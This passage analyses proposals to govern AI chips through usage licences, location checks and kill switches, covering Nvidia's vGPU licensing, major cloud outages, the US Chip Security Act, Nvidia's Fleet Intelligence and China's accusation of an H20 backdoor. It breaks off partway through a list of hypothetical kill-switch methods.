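Nvidia faced similar choices with its vGPU software, which divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). Nvidia's *Licensing* describes the rules for the version that handles AI and other computing work. Each virtual machine requests a licence when it starts, holds it while running and returns it at shutdown. If it never gets one, it runs at full speed for 20 minutes before the software cuts its computing performance to an idle level. A machine that had a licence and then lost contact with the server gets seven days at full speed by default. Full speed returns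 as soon as it obtains a valid licence.

Nvidia's sample status report for this system shows a licensed H100, so a licence check already affects the speed of some of the chips that governance proposals are about. However, the check is in software, and Nvidia designed it for paying customers. The default lease for its graphics products is one day, and customers can choose anything from ten minutes to seven days, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. In some set-ups Nvidia makes no technical check and relies on the licence agreement. A user could probably cheat by restarting the virtual machine repeatedly to renew the 20 free minutes. Petrie's design has no such free period.

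Customers can also choose between a licence server that Nvidia hosts and one they install on their own premises. The local server has no connection to Nvidia, so customers download licences from Nvidia's website and load them by hand. They can link up to nine local servers so that another takes over if one fails. A machine with no network connection can use a licence file stored on the machine itself. In recent versions, the file that sets up a local server is valid for three years.

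A local server would protect an operator from most outages at a regulator, but it would weaken the regulator's control. An operator with a three-year supply of licences could ignore a refusal for up to three years. The server would also need its own signing key, because Petrie's chips include a fresh random number in every request, so nobody can sign the reply in advance. The regulator would have to keep a key that can issue licences on the premises of the company it is meant to restrain. It could limit misuse by making the key valid for only a few weeks and only for certain chips.

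Even this lenient system sometimes rejects honest customers. NVIDIA warns that a licence request fails if the clocks on the customer's machine and the server differ by more than ten minutes, often because one clock was not adjusted for daylight saving. The rule exists to catch customers who set their clocks back to extend a licence. Petrie's design avoids this problem by counting clock cycles, but stricter tests for cheating will generally produce more false alarms.

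### Checks that failed in practice

On 6 December 2018, the British mobile network O2 had a failure much like a lapsed licence. It used software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson to manage phones' connections as they moved around. Ericsson had built a security certificate, a signed file with an expiry date, into the software, which failed when the certificate expired at 4:30 that morning. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, records that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. They lost mobile data and at times could not make calls or receive messages. The fault also hit the SoftBank network in Japan, some British hospital trusts and London's transport timetable service, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

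An expired certificate cut O2 off without anyone deciding to do so. The certificate was part of the software, so it expired at the same time in every copy of the affected versions. Staggered expiry dates would have limited the damage. O2 had no simple way to renew the certificate. The company called in its incident team within 20 minutes, but O2 and Ericsson needed around 12 hours to find a fix that worked. Nobody had told O2 that the certificate posed a risk, and Ofcom accepted that O2's normal tests of new software could not have found the problem.

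The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the Google system that checks requests from customers' software against usage quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, which the booking-software company Ventrata reposted, the fault was in code for an extra quota check that Google had added on 29 May. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no policy yet triggered it.

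At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the change around the world within seconds, according to the part of its report that Willison (2025) quotes. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* explains that the new code then crashed when it tried to use data that did not exist. Service Control kept restarting and crashing in every region.

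Google had included a "red button" that could turn off the new check. Its engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. Google's first summary, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, says most regions recovered within two hours. Recovery took much longer in one large American region, where the policy database became overloaded. The summary says the whole incident lasted three hours, but later accounts say about seven.

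A failed licence check could do more damage than Service Control did. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that the fault did not directly affect infrastructure already running. An expired usage licence, by contrast, stops a chip while it is working. A designer could get closer to Google's arrangement by having chips check for a licence only when a new job starts, but a job the regulator wanted to stop could then run to its end.

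A licence server could also suffer the kind of overload that slowed Google's recovery. If a million chips renew 24-hour licences at expiry, a seven-hour outage would leave about 290,000 requests waiting. A server that can handle twice the normal load would need another seven hours to clear them. Signing is fast, so extra capacity would be cheap, but the holder would have to buy it in advance.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had an outage on 2 February 2026 because a routine job that blocks anonymous access to stored files ran on some of Microsoft's own storage accounts that needed such access. Microsoft's *Azure status history* attributes the error to a data synchronisation problem in the logic that selected the accounts. Many of them held small programs that Azure installs on virtual machines. Customers in several regions could not start new virtual machines or expand their capacity,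 and the disruption lasted more than ten hours, as Singal reported.

A regulator could make the same kind of mistake with a server that ran perfectly but refused the wrong chips. Haranas recounts another example, also from February 2026, in which a clean-up job at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Long licences give some protection against such errors, because an operator wrongly refused renewal still has time to complain. But if chips obeyed signed cancellations, a mistaken cancellation could stop them at once.

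The table applies the formulas above to a licence server that was down for as long as each of these services.

| Length of outage | 24-hour licence, renewed at expiry | 24-hour licence, renewed halfway | 30-day licence, renewed at expiry | 30-day licence, renewed halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours (Google Cloud, 2025) | 29% stop | None | 1.0% | None |
| 10 hours (Azure, February 2026) | 42% | None | 1.4% | None |
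| 23 hours (O2, 2018) | 96% | 92% | 3.2% | None |

Companies with large engineering teams still have outages that last nearly a day. On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft cut off e-mail and other office services in 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that some customers lost service for just under a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that appeared when maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic had moved to the affected servers and North American demand was at its peak. No licence or policy check was involved.

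A key holder should plan for an outage of at least a day. Month-long licences renewed halfway through their term would easily outlast such an outage, but daily licences would not. The outage objection is strong against short licences and fairly weak against long ones, provided the outage ends. If the holder lost the key for good, even month-long licences would only postpone the shutdown, so any fail-closed scheme needs a backup key that the chips already accept.

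### When an outsider runs the check

Cloud customers already depend on central checks that can fail worldwide, as supporters of governance keys can reasonably point out. Some even keep their encryption keys with an outside service, knowing that they could lose access to their data if it failed. But a single licence holder for the whole industry could stop competing clouds at the same time. When Google's check failed, a customer who had prepared could move work to Amazon or Microsoft, which would not help if the chips there needed licences from the same failed server.

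Moving work is most urgent in a disaster. In March 2026 drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Haranas reports that customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. Under Petrie's design, any spare chips Amazon switched on to take that work would have needed licences before they could operate.

The holder could also pass on failures from its own suppliers. Google's June 2025 outage disrupted several Cloudflare services because Cloudflare depended on Google. If a regulator rented servers from one of the clouds it licensed, an outage at that cloud could cause problems for all the others.

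Repairs would also be harder. Google's engineers could inspect the faulty check and turn it off, whereas O2 had to work out with Ericsson what had gone wrong in Ericsson's software. An operator waiting for a regulator's licence would be worse off than O2 because it could not lawfully replace or bypass the failed part. If operators could bypass the check on their own, an operator that had been refused a licence could do so too. The regulator could instead authorise a second organisation to issue licences when it cannot do so itself. It could also sign its refusals and state a reason, so that an operator that received no reply would know to look for a fault.

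Companies and regulators would also have different incentives. A cloud company loses money and customers while its service is down, so it has a strong reason to let requests through when a check breaks. After the June outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open. Nvidia's seven-day grace period reflects a similar preference, since Nvidia loses less from a few days of unlicensed use than from angering a customer. A regulator would have more to fear from a banned training run that continued during an outage than from lawful chips that stopped, because operators and their customers would bear most of the losses. It would therefore tend to prefer short licences and chips that fail closed.

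A chip designer that held the key would have a commercial reason to keep its customers' chips running. Public bodies can also run dependable systems when they have the staff and a clear duty to do so. Central banks, for example, operate payment systems that commercial banks need every working day. A chip regulator would need engineers on call around the clock, as well as staff to assess licence applications.

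Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a seven-hour outage would cost one affected business about $13 million. O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to IT Pro's *O2 outage*. It could do so because Ericsson supplied it under a commercial contract. An operator would usually have no such contract with a regulator, and many governments are legally protected from damages claims over regulatory decisions.

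The operator's own customers would still expect it to pay. After the Google failure, Cloudflare apologised and said "we are ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies", as quoted in IT Pro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. A company legally required to use a regulator's licence server has not chosen that dependency and cannot switch suppliers. Ofcom cleared O2 of breaking its legal duties because the company had taken appropriate precautions, but stressed that using an outside supplier does not excuse a network operator from those duties. A law requiring usage licences could protect operators from penalties on similar grounds, but it would also need a rule on who compensates customers when the government's server fails.

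## Nvidia's rejection of kill switches and the US chip-tracking bill

Nvidia designs most of the chips that a usage licence would govern, and it has publicly refused to build such controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, gave the reasons in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog on 5 August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Some American policymakers wanted a way to disable GPUs remotely, and other people suspected Nvidia had already built one. Reber answered that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

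He argued that secret backdoors and hard-coded controls that act from a single point are always bad ideas, and that the Clipper chip of the 1990s had shown this in both cases. He also distinguished software that users control from a switch wired into the chip. These claims make a strong case against usage licences but a much weaker one against location checks.

### Reber's four claims

Reber objects to single-point controls because they violate defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure can compromise or shut down a system. A fail-closed chip that must keep renewing a licence from one server does violate it. Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the machines that use Nvidia's GPUs, and machines like these could stop if that server failed.

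But "always" is too strong, because Nvidia's own firmware key is a hard-coded, single-point control, and Nvidia and its customers accept the risk. Reber's argument would be stronger if it were based on who benefits. The firmware key protects the same operator that bears the risk of its theft, whereas a licence key puts the operator at risk mainly for other people's benefit. The objection mostly does not apply to location checks, because if the server that times the replies fails, the chips keep computing and the inspectors lose some data.

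Reber next condemns secret backdoors, which hardly anyone would defend. He compares them to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read memory they should not have had access to, and recalls how quickly governments and industry moved to fix them. Those flaws were accidental, and chip owners did not know about them. The designs for governance keys, by contrast, are public, and a buyer would know that the chip had one. Only the private key would be secret, as in any signature scheme. Outside researchers could test a disclosed mechanism before it shipped.

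Disclosing a control answers only part of the objection. Reber opposes controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", and disclosure provides only the knowledge. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips, and can legally buy them only with a licence check, has not consented in any strong sense. A disclosed kill switch can also break down or be misused by someone who gains control of it. This part of the argument therefore rules out hidden mechanisms, even those that only read a chip's location, but does not settle whether a disclosed one is acceptable.

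The Clipper chip fits Reber's argument poorly as a precedent, because its best-known flaw let users escape the government's access and did not expose their calls. The chip also let officials decrypt conversations, whereas a licence key decrypts nothing and a timed reply gives only a rough distance. The closest equivalent would be a firmware key held by the government, which could use it to install software that copied customers' data. Reber makes a stronger point when he adds that the mere existence of the backdoor damaged users' confidence. Foreign buyers might likewise avoid a chip with a tracking feature, even a harmless one. Nvidia knows its customers well, but it is not a neutral source on how they would react.

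Finally, Reber rejects the comparison some people draw between kill switches and the features that let phone owners locate or wipe a lost phone remotely. Those features, he says, are optional and controlled by the owner. He likens a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Some American car lenders do fit devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments. Borrowers agree to this in the loan contract so they can get credit, much as a country that could not otherwise import AI chips might accept a usage licence.

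User control is a real safeguard, but it is useless against chip smugglers, who will turn the feature off. The line between hardware and software matters less than Reber suggests. Petrie's 2024 licences would arrive in a firmware update and could still stop a chip. Attestation relies on a key fused into the silicon but cannot stop a chip. Nvidia's own vGPU software slows an unlicensed virtual machine to an idle level. Customers agreed to that in a contract, which fits Reber's insistence on consent, but it shows that software can withhold computing power as effectively as a hardware switch.

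Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. China brought in $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). A foreign buyer who feared an American kill switch might turn to another supplier. Nvidia also gets paid for a chip whether or not a later owner smuggles it. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. These interests don't make Reber's argument wrong, and cloud operators have their own reasons to fear a failed licence server, but they are a reason to be wary of how broadly he put it. The leading bill in Congress would have required location checks, which Reber did not discuss apart from the comparison with phones.

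### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the chip-tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. He has revised it several times, most recently in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips carry or come with a way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The main destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

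The June version covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced computing, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors and network switches. It would also exempt most medical scanners, as well as the game consoles and casino machines on Reber's list. The requirements would not apply to any chip inside the United States, but they would apply to covered chips in American companies' data centres abroad.

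Commerce could accept any of these methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certification that all the chips are accounted for, by a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location checks, in which a trusted landmark server times the chip's reply, using software or firmware
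- other methods, or combinations of methods, that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The first two need no cryptography. To certify its own chips, an American company would have to control them continuously, including during repair and disposal. Microsoft or Amazon could probably do this for a data centre in Frankfurt, so no outsider would gain any technical power over those chips. A German company running the same chips could certify itself only if Commerce judged it reliable. Otherwise it would have to let in auditors or answer pings. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The burden would therefore tend to fall on foreign operators, which matters for the sovereignty objection even though nobody could switch off their chips.

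Supporters disagree about how precise a ping can be. CAIS Action Fund expects it to place a chip within about 50 miles. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 0.54 milliseconds to cover 50 miles and back, and the chip must also sign its answer within that time. This precision would therefore need a landmark server close to every data centre and a very fast reply. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would identify the country a chip is in. He thought this would still help a great deal, because export officials currently have no idea which chips to investigate first.

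Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days after the law took effect to send Congress a study of the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. The final rules could require companies to notify BIS, the export-control office, when a check fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The scheme is fail-open, meaning that a chip keeps working after a failed check, and it relies on investigators and penalties for enforcement.

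The bill also rules out reading the section as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable or limit a chip that left a permitted area. The same clause rules out reading the section as directing Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

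CAIS Action Fund overstates this clause by describing it as an explicit ban on kill switches. The clause prevents the section from being read as an order to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly stop Commerce from choosing to require one, and another part of the bill lets the department demand "enhanced" mechanisms if it later finds them appropriate. A court might well read the clause as limiting that power too, since it would be odd for Congress to single out kill switches and then allow them. But the next lines preserve whatever authority Commerce already has under other export laws, so if the department can already attach technical conditions to an export licence, the bill would not change that. A plain prohibition would better protect an operator worried about a kill switch.

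### How the bill changed

The first version of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), from that May, gave critics better grounds for fearing a kill switch. It had no clause about kill switches, but it directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and to require any extra mechanisms it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to mean slowing chips down or building in a kill switch. That was reasonable, because it is hard to think what else modifying a smuggled chip's functionality could mean.

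The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July 2025, added the list of accepted methods and the clause on kill switches and geofencing. It came three weeks before Reber's post, so the bill's drafters had already moved away from what he most opposed. By June 2026 the bill had also dropped the instructions to study workload checks and changes to a chip's functions. However, the July draft excluded mechanisms that would "undermine" cybersecurity, while later text excludes only those that would "meaningfully" undermine it, which leaves room for small losses of security.

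The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the bill on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provisions and compares its deadlines with those of the original bill.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
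| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable check for illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same check, as far as it fits what Commerce has recommended |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must require reports of failed checks | The final rule may require them |
| First review of stronger mechanisms due | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
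| If Commerce finds stronger ones appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Nearly every change made the bill slower or looser. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants much faster action, calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the law passed. She also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. The smuggler in the CNAS case, who fooled inspectors in Malaysia, could also have fooled auditors if he had known when they were coming.

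The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten full-time employees to administer the March version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Ten people could write regulations and process licence applications, but not also run a licence server day and night for millions of chips, which suggests the Act is far from the licensing schemes that Nvidia fears.

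The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then looked for a faster route than a separate vote in each chamber. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill.

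The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the three, since it was among the three chip bills under negotiation in November. It was not yet law on 4 December, and the final text was due within days. Negotiators could still have changed any provision described here, including the clause on kill switches.

### The industry's objections and the replies

The chip industry opposed the bill even after these changes. Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026) that the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing such features into law could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

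CAIS Action Fund replies that working prototypes already run on H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop". An earlier letter from trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before any law required it. CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can supply that proof without deploying the technology globally. The associations still have a point about testing, because a prototype on a few cooperative machines reveals little about how the checks would perform on a million chips, some of whose owners would be trying to fake the answers.

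The charge of infeasibility is weaker because it applies to on-chip mechanisms, and the bill also accepts audits in which inspectors count chips. Audits also address the associations' complaint that some data centres have no internet connection. But Commerce would decide which methods to accept from each company, so a company could not be sure of being allowed to choose audits.

CAIS Action Fund argues that pings would add no new hardware weaknesses, because they would use attestation features that Nvidia already sells and would be delivered in a software update. That is true of the hardware, but the software that answered the pings would be new code and would need a live connection, so the attack surface would grow slightly. It would grow much less than under a licensing scheme, because an intruder who took over a landmark server could not use it to stop the chips.

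CAIS Action Fund is less convincing on privacy. It says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion. But every version of the bill, from May 2025 to June 2026, would let Commerce verify the location of exported chips itself and record where each one is and who uses it. Rehman complains that keeping these records would be optional. A foreign cloud company should still assume that the US government could end up with a list of its AI chips.

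The disagreement about trust is harder to settle because neither side has sales figures from a comparable scheme. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but predicts that a government mandate would give the impression that American control over the technology is deepening. Supporters expect a mandate to help sales. When officials cannot tell where chips go, they are left to restrict exports to whole regions with a smuggling problem, which gives buyers there a strong reason to look for Chinese chips. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend looser controls for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms, so a buyer would have to weigh being watched against having no chips. Both sides also include companies with money at stake. Firms that track sensitive shipments could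 expect more business if the bill passed, and Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six of them had endorsed it.

The bill's May 2025 text covered every chip and computer in the listed export-control categories. A limit to chips for AI data centres first appeared in the July 2025 draft, and the June 2026 amendment makes it firm. Supporters nonetheless claim that the bill was always narrowly aimed at such chips, as *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports. Now that the bill is narrower, the strongest remaining objection is about how it looks to foreign customers, who may not read the clause on kill switches or may reason that a Congress that wrote it can delete it.

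### Fleet Intelligence

While its trade association was calling chip tracking potentially infeasible, Nvidia was building a monitoring service that comes close to it, which it announced in December 2025 and now sells as Fleet Intelligence. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends measurements of each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors to a website that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can view its whole fleet. Nvidia planned to publish the agent's source code so that anyone could inspect it.

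The design followed Reber's rules closely. The service was optional, customers installed it themselves, and they could choose what data to send. It was read-only, so it could not change a GPU's settings or operation. In the announcement, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But the dashboard grouped machines by physical location, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Seven months earlier, Reuters had reported that Nvidia said publicly it could not track its products after selling them.

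In November 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that he had discussed the bill's technical requirements with Nvidia representatives and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Newsroom America, which relays the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The claim therefore rests on Foster's word, and he wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, because Nvidia had publicly called the software feasible to develop and had since released a product that does part of the job.

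On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, to support BIS audits of their chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 140,000 chips that the CAIS Action Fund estimates smugglers took into China in a single year.

With this decision, Nvidia gives up part of Reber's fourth claim. He had defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but it is no longer optional for these customers. Nvidia has also accepted that a seller may reasonably demand to know where its chips are, and that this information may go to a government. It is now difficult for Nvidia to argue that location checks are wrong in principle or beyond its technical ability, though it can still argue about who should impose them and how.

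Nvidia has made no concession on kill switches. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, and if Nvidia's website went down, operators would lose their dashboards but their GPUs would keep running. Nvidia can pressure a neocloud that refuses to install the agent by declining to sell it more chips, but the chips already in its racks would keep working. A company can require customers to report on their chips and, without contradicting itself, refuse to build a way to shut those chips down. Reber's post did not distinguish between reading data from a chip and permitting it to run.

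The tool also offers limited protection against smuggling. Because the operator installs the agent, a smuggler can leave it off or sell the chips to a buyer who leaves it off. A missing report could prompt an inspection, but only if Nvidia or BIS knew which chips should be reporting. The requirement does not cover other kinds of customer, such as a company that buys servers for its own use.

Fleet Intelligence can reveal more about an operator than the check in the Chip Security Act would. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, while measurements of power and workload can show when a company is training a model and how hard its machines are working. CAIS Action Fund makes this point about the data that Nvidia's customers already collect. Someone who broke into Nvidia's portal might get this information for many competing clouds. Customers can limit what they send, although those who must satisfy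 an auditor may feel less free to do so.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. He told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he said in his opening statement that it had not knowingly sold chips to firms that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

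In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), much of the questioning concerns Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. The admission that smuggling happens matters most for the argument about governance keys. If Nvidia sold only to buyers it believed were honest and the chips still reached China, then checking buyers before the sale was not enough, and some check after the sale is needed. That supports audits and location checks, but it does not show that chips need a kill switch, since nobody has yet tried location checks on a large scale and found that they fail.

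### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce legislation in the new year that would go further than the Chip Security Act by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could not connect until the licence was verified.

This would revive the half of Foster's original plan that did not become a requirement in the bill. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips, to confirm that they were where their export licences allowed, and rules to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Reuters noted that preventing startup would be technically more complex, and the Chip Security Act as introduced called only for a study of how to modify illegally acquired chips.

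An operating licence that expires and needs renewal is a usage licence, and whoever could refuse to renew it would have a kill switch. Reber's argument about single points of failure would then apply fully. The damage from a failure would depend heavily on what Foster means by "connect", and he has not yet published a bill.

A smuggler could avoid a check that controls internet access by running the chips on a closed network, because the thousands of chips used to train a large AI model constantly exchange data with one another but need little outside connection. A check that controls the links between chips would be much harder to escape. An unlicensed GPU could still run a small model alone, but would be nearly useless for large-scale training. However, a faulty licence server could then also cause more disruption for lawful operators.

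The effect of a licence-server outage would also depend on when chips are checked. If they were checked only on connecting, an outage would not stop chips that were already running, much as Google's broken quota check left existing machines running in June 2025. Chips that had to reconnect during the outage, for instance after a power cut or a repair, would be at risk. If licences could also expire while a chip was working, operators would face the shutdowns calculated earlier for daily and monthly licences.

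Foster would also have to decide whose chips need a licence. His 2025 plan concerned export controls. If the law covered only exported chips, operators abroad would bear all the risk of outages, and the US government or someone acting for it would decide each renewal. If it also covered domestic chips, it would apply to the large American cloud companies, whose domestic data centres the Chip Security Act exempts, and they would probably fight it much harder.

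The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act would not block Foster's plans, because it governs only how that Act is interpreted, and Congress can pass a different law later. The Act could even make those plans easier to carry out, because a licensing authority would need a register of exported chips and their users, and chips that can prove their identity to a landmark server. If Commerce used its powers fully, it would have the register, and many of the chips would already have that ability. Opponents who call tracking a first step towards a kill switch can point to Foster's own plans.

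The second step would not follow automatically. It would take another vote in Congress and new firmware that made each chip wait for a valid licence. Nvidia would have to write and sign that firmware after publicly promising never to build a kill switch.

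## China's accusation that Nvidia's H20 has a backdoor

When Nvidia published its case against kill switches in August 2025, it was also defending itself to Chinese regulators. They had asked whether the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, already had the tracking and shutdown functions that some American lawmakers wanted.

### The summons of 31 July

Nvidia developed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to comply with limits that the United States placed on AI chip exports in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the reversal during a visit to Beijing. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Asia Times valued the order at about $3.6 billion.

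Suspicion of foreign chips was already growing in China. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips and remotely control devices. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Later that week the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

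China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's notice in full. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

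A summons is a fairly mild measure in Chinese law and is not normally a penalty. Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

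### The campaign in state media

On 1 August, news outlets reported that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had attacked Nvidia in a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?". The commentary demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025).

According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, the commentary was a post on the *People's Daily* WeChat commentary account, with a video version for a chatty series, and never appeared in the newspaper. Its writer, Meng Fanzhe, helps to edit the paper's commentary page but did not sign as "a *People's Daily* commentator", the byline used for the leadership's agreed view. He introduced himself as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" and invited readers to leave comments. David Bandurski, the project's director, considers the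 post an attack-dog tactic that foreign news outlets amplified by treating it as a statement from China's leadership.

His evidence about the byline and the place of publication is persuasive. The post still came from a party employee on a party account, so it was official in a looser sense, and Nvidia could not safely ignore it. It is poor evidence, though, of what China's leaders believed about the H20. The CAC had already asked Nvidia for proof, and its notice is much better evidence of the government's position.

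Nvidia published Reber's post on 5 August and issued a Chinese version the next day, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, replied with a long article on how the United States could put backdoors into chips. The article concluded that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it. Nvidia repeated its denial that day, Samaa TV reported.

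### What the accusation was based on

The CAC cited American proposals and unnamed American experts, but it published no test of an H20, no suspicious code and no example of a chip that had reported its location or shut down. The German technology site heise wrote in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) that it knew of no confirmation that the alleged technology existed and could not tell which experts the CAC meant. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at a Washington advisory firm, was sceptical for the same reason, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

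Yuyuan Tantian supplied more technical detail but no test results. The article, which circulates in machine translation as Yuyuan Tantian's *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), describes three ways in which someone could build a kill switch into an H20:

- A hidden circuit in the power-management module could cut the power, or make the voltage unstable, once the chip reached a preset running time, temperature or voltage.
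- Altered start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to start.
- An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program its chips, could carry an instruction that activated a backdoor.

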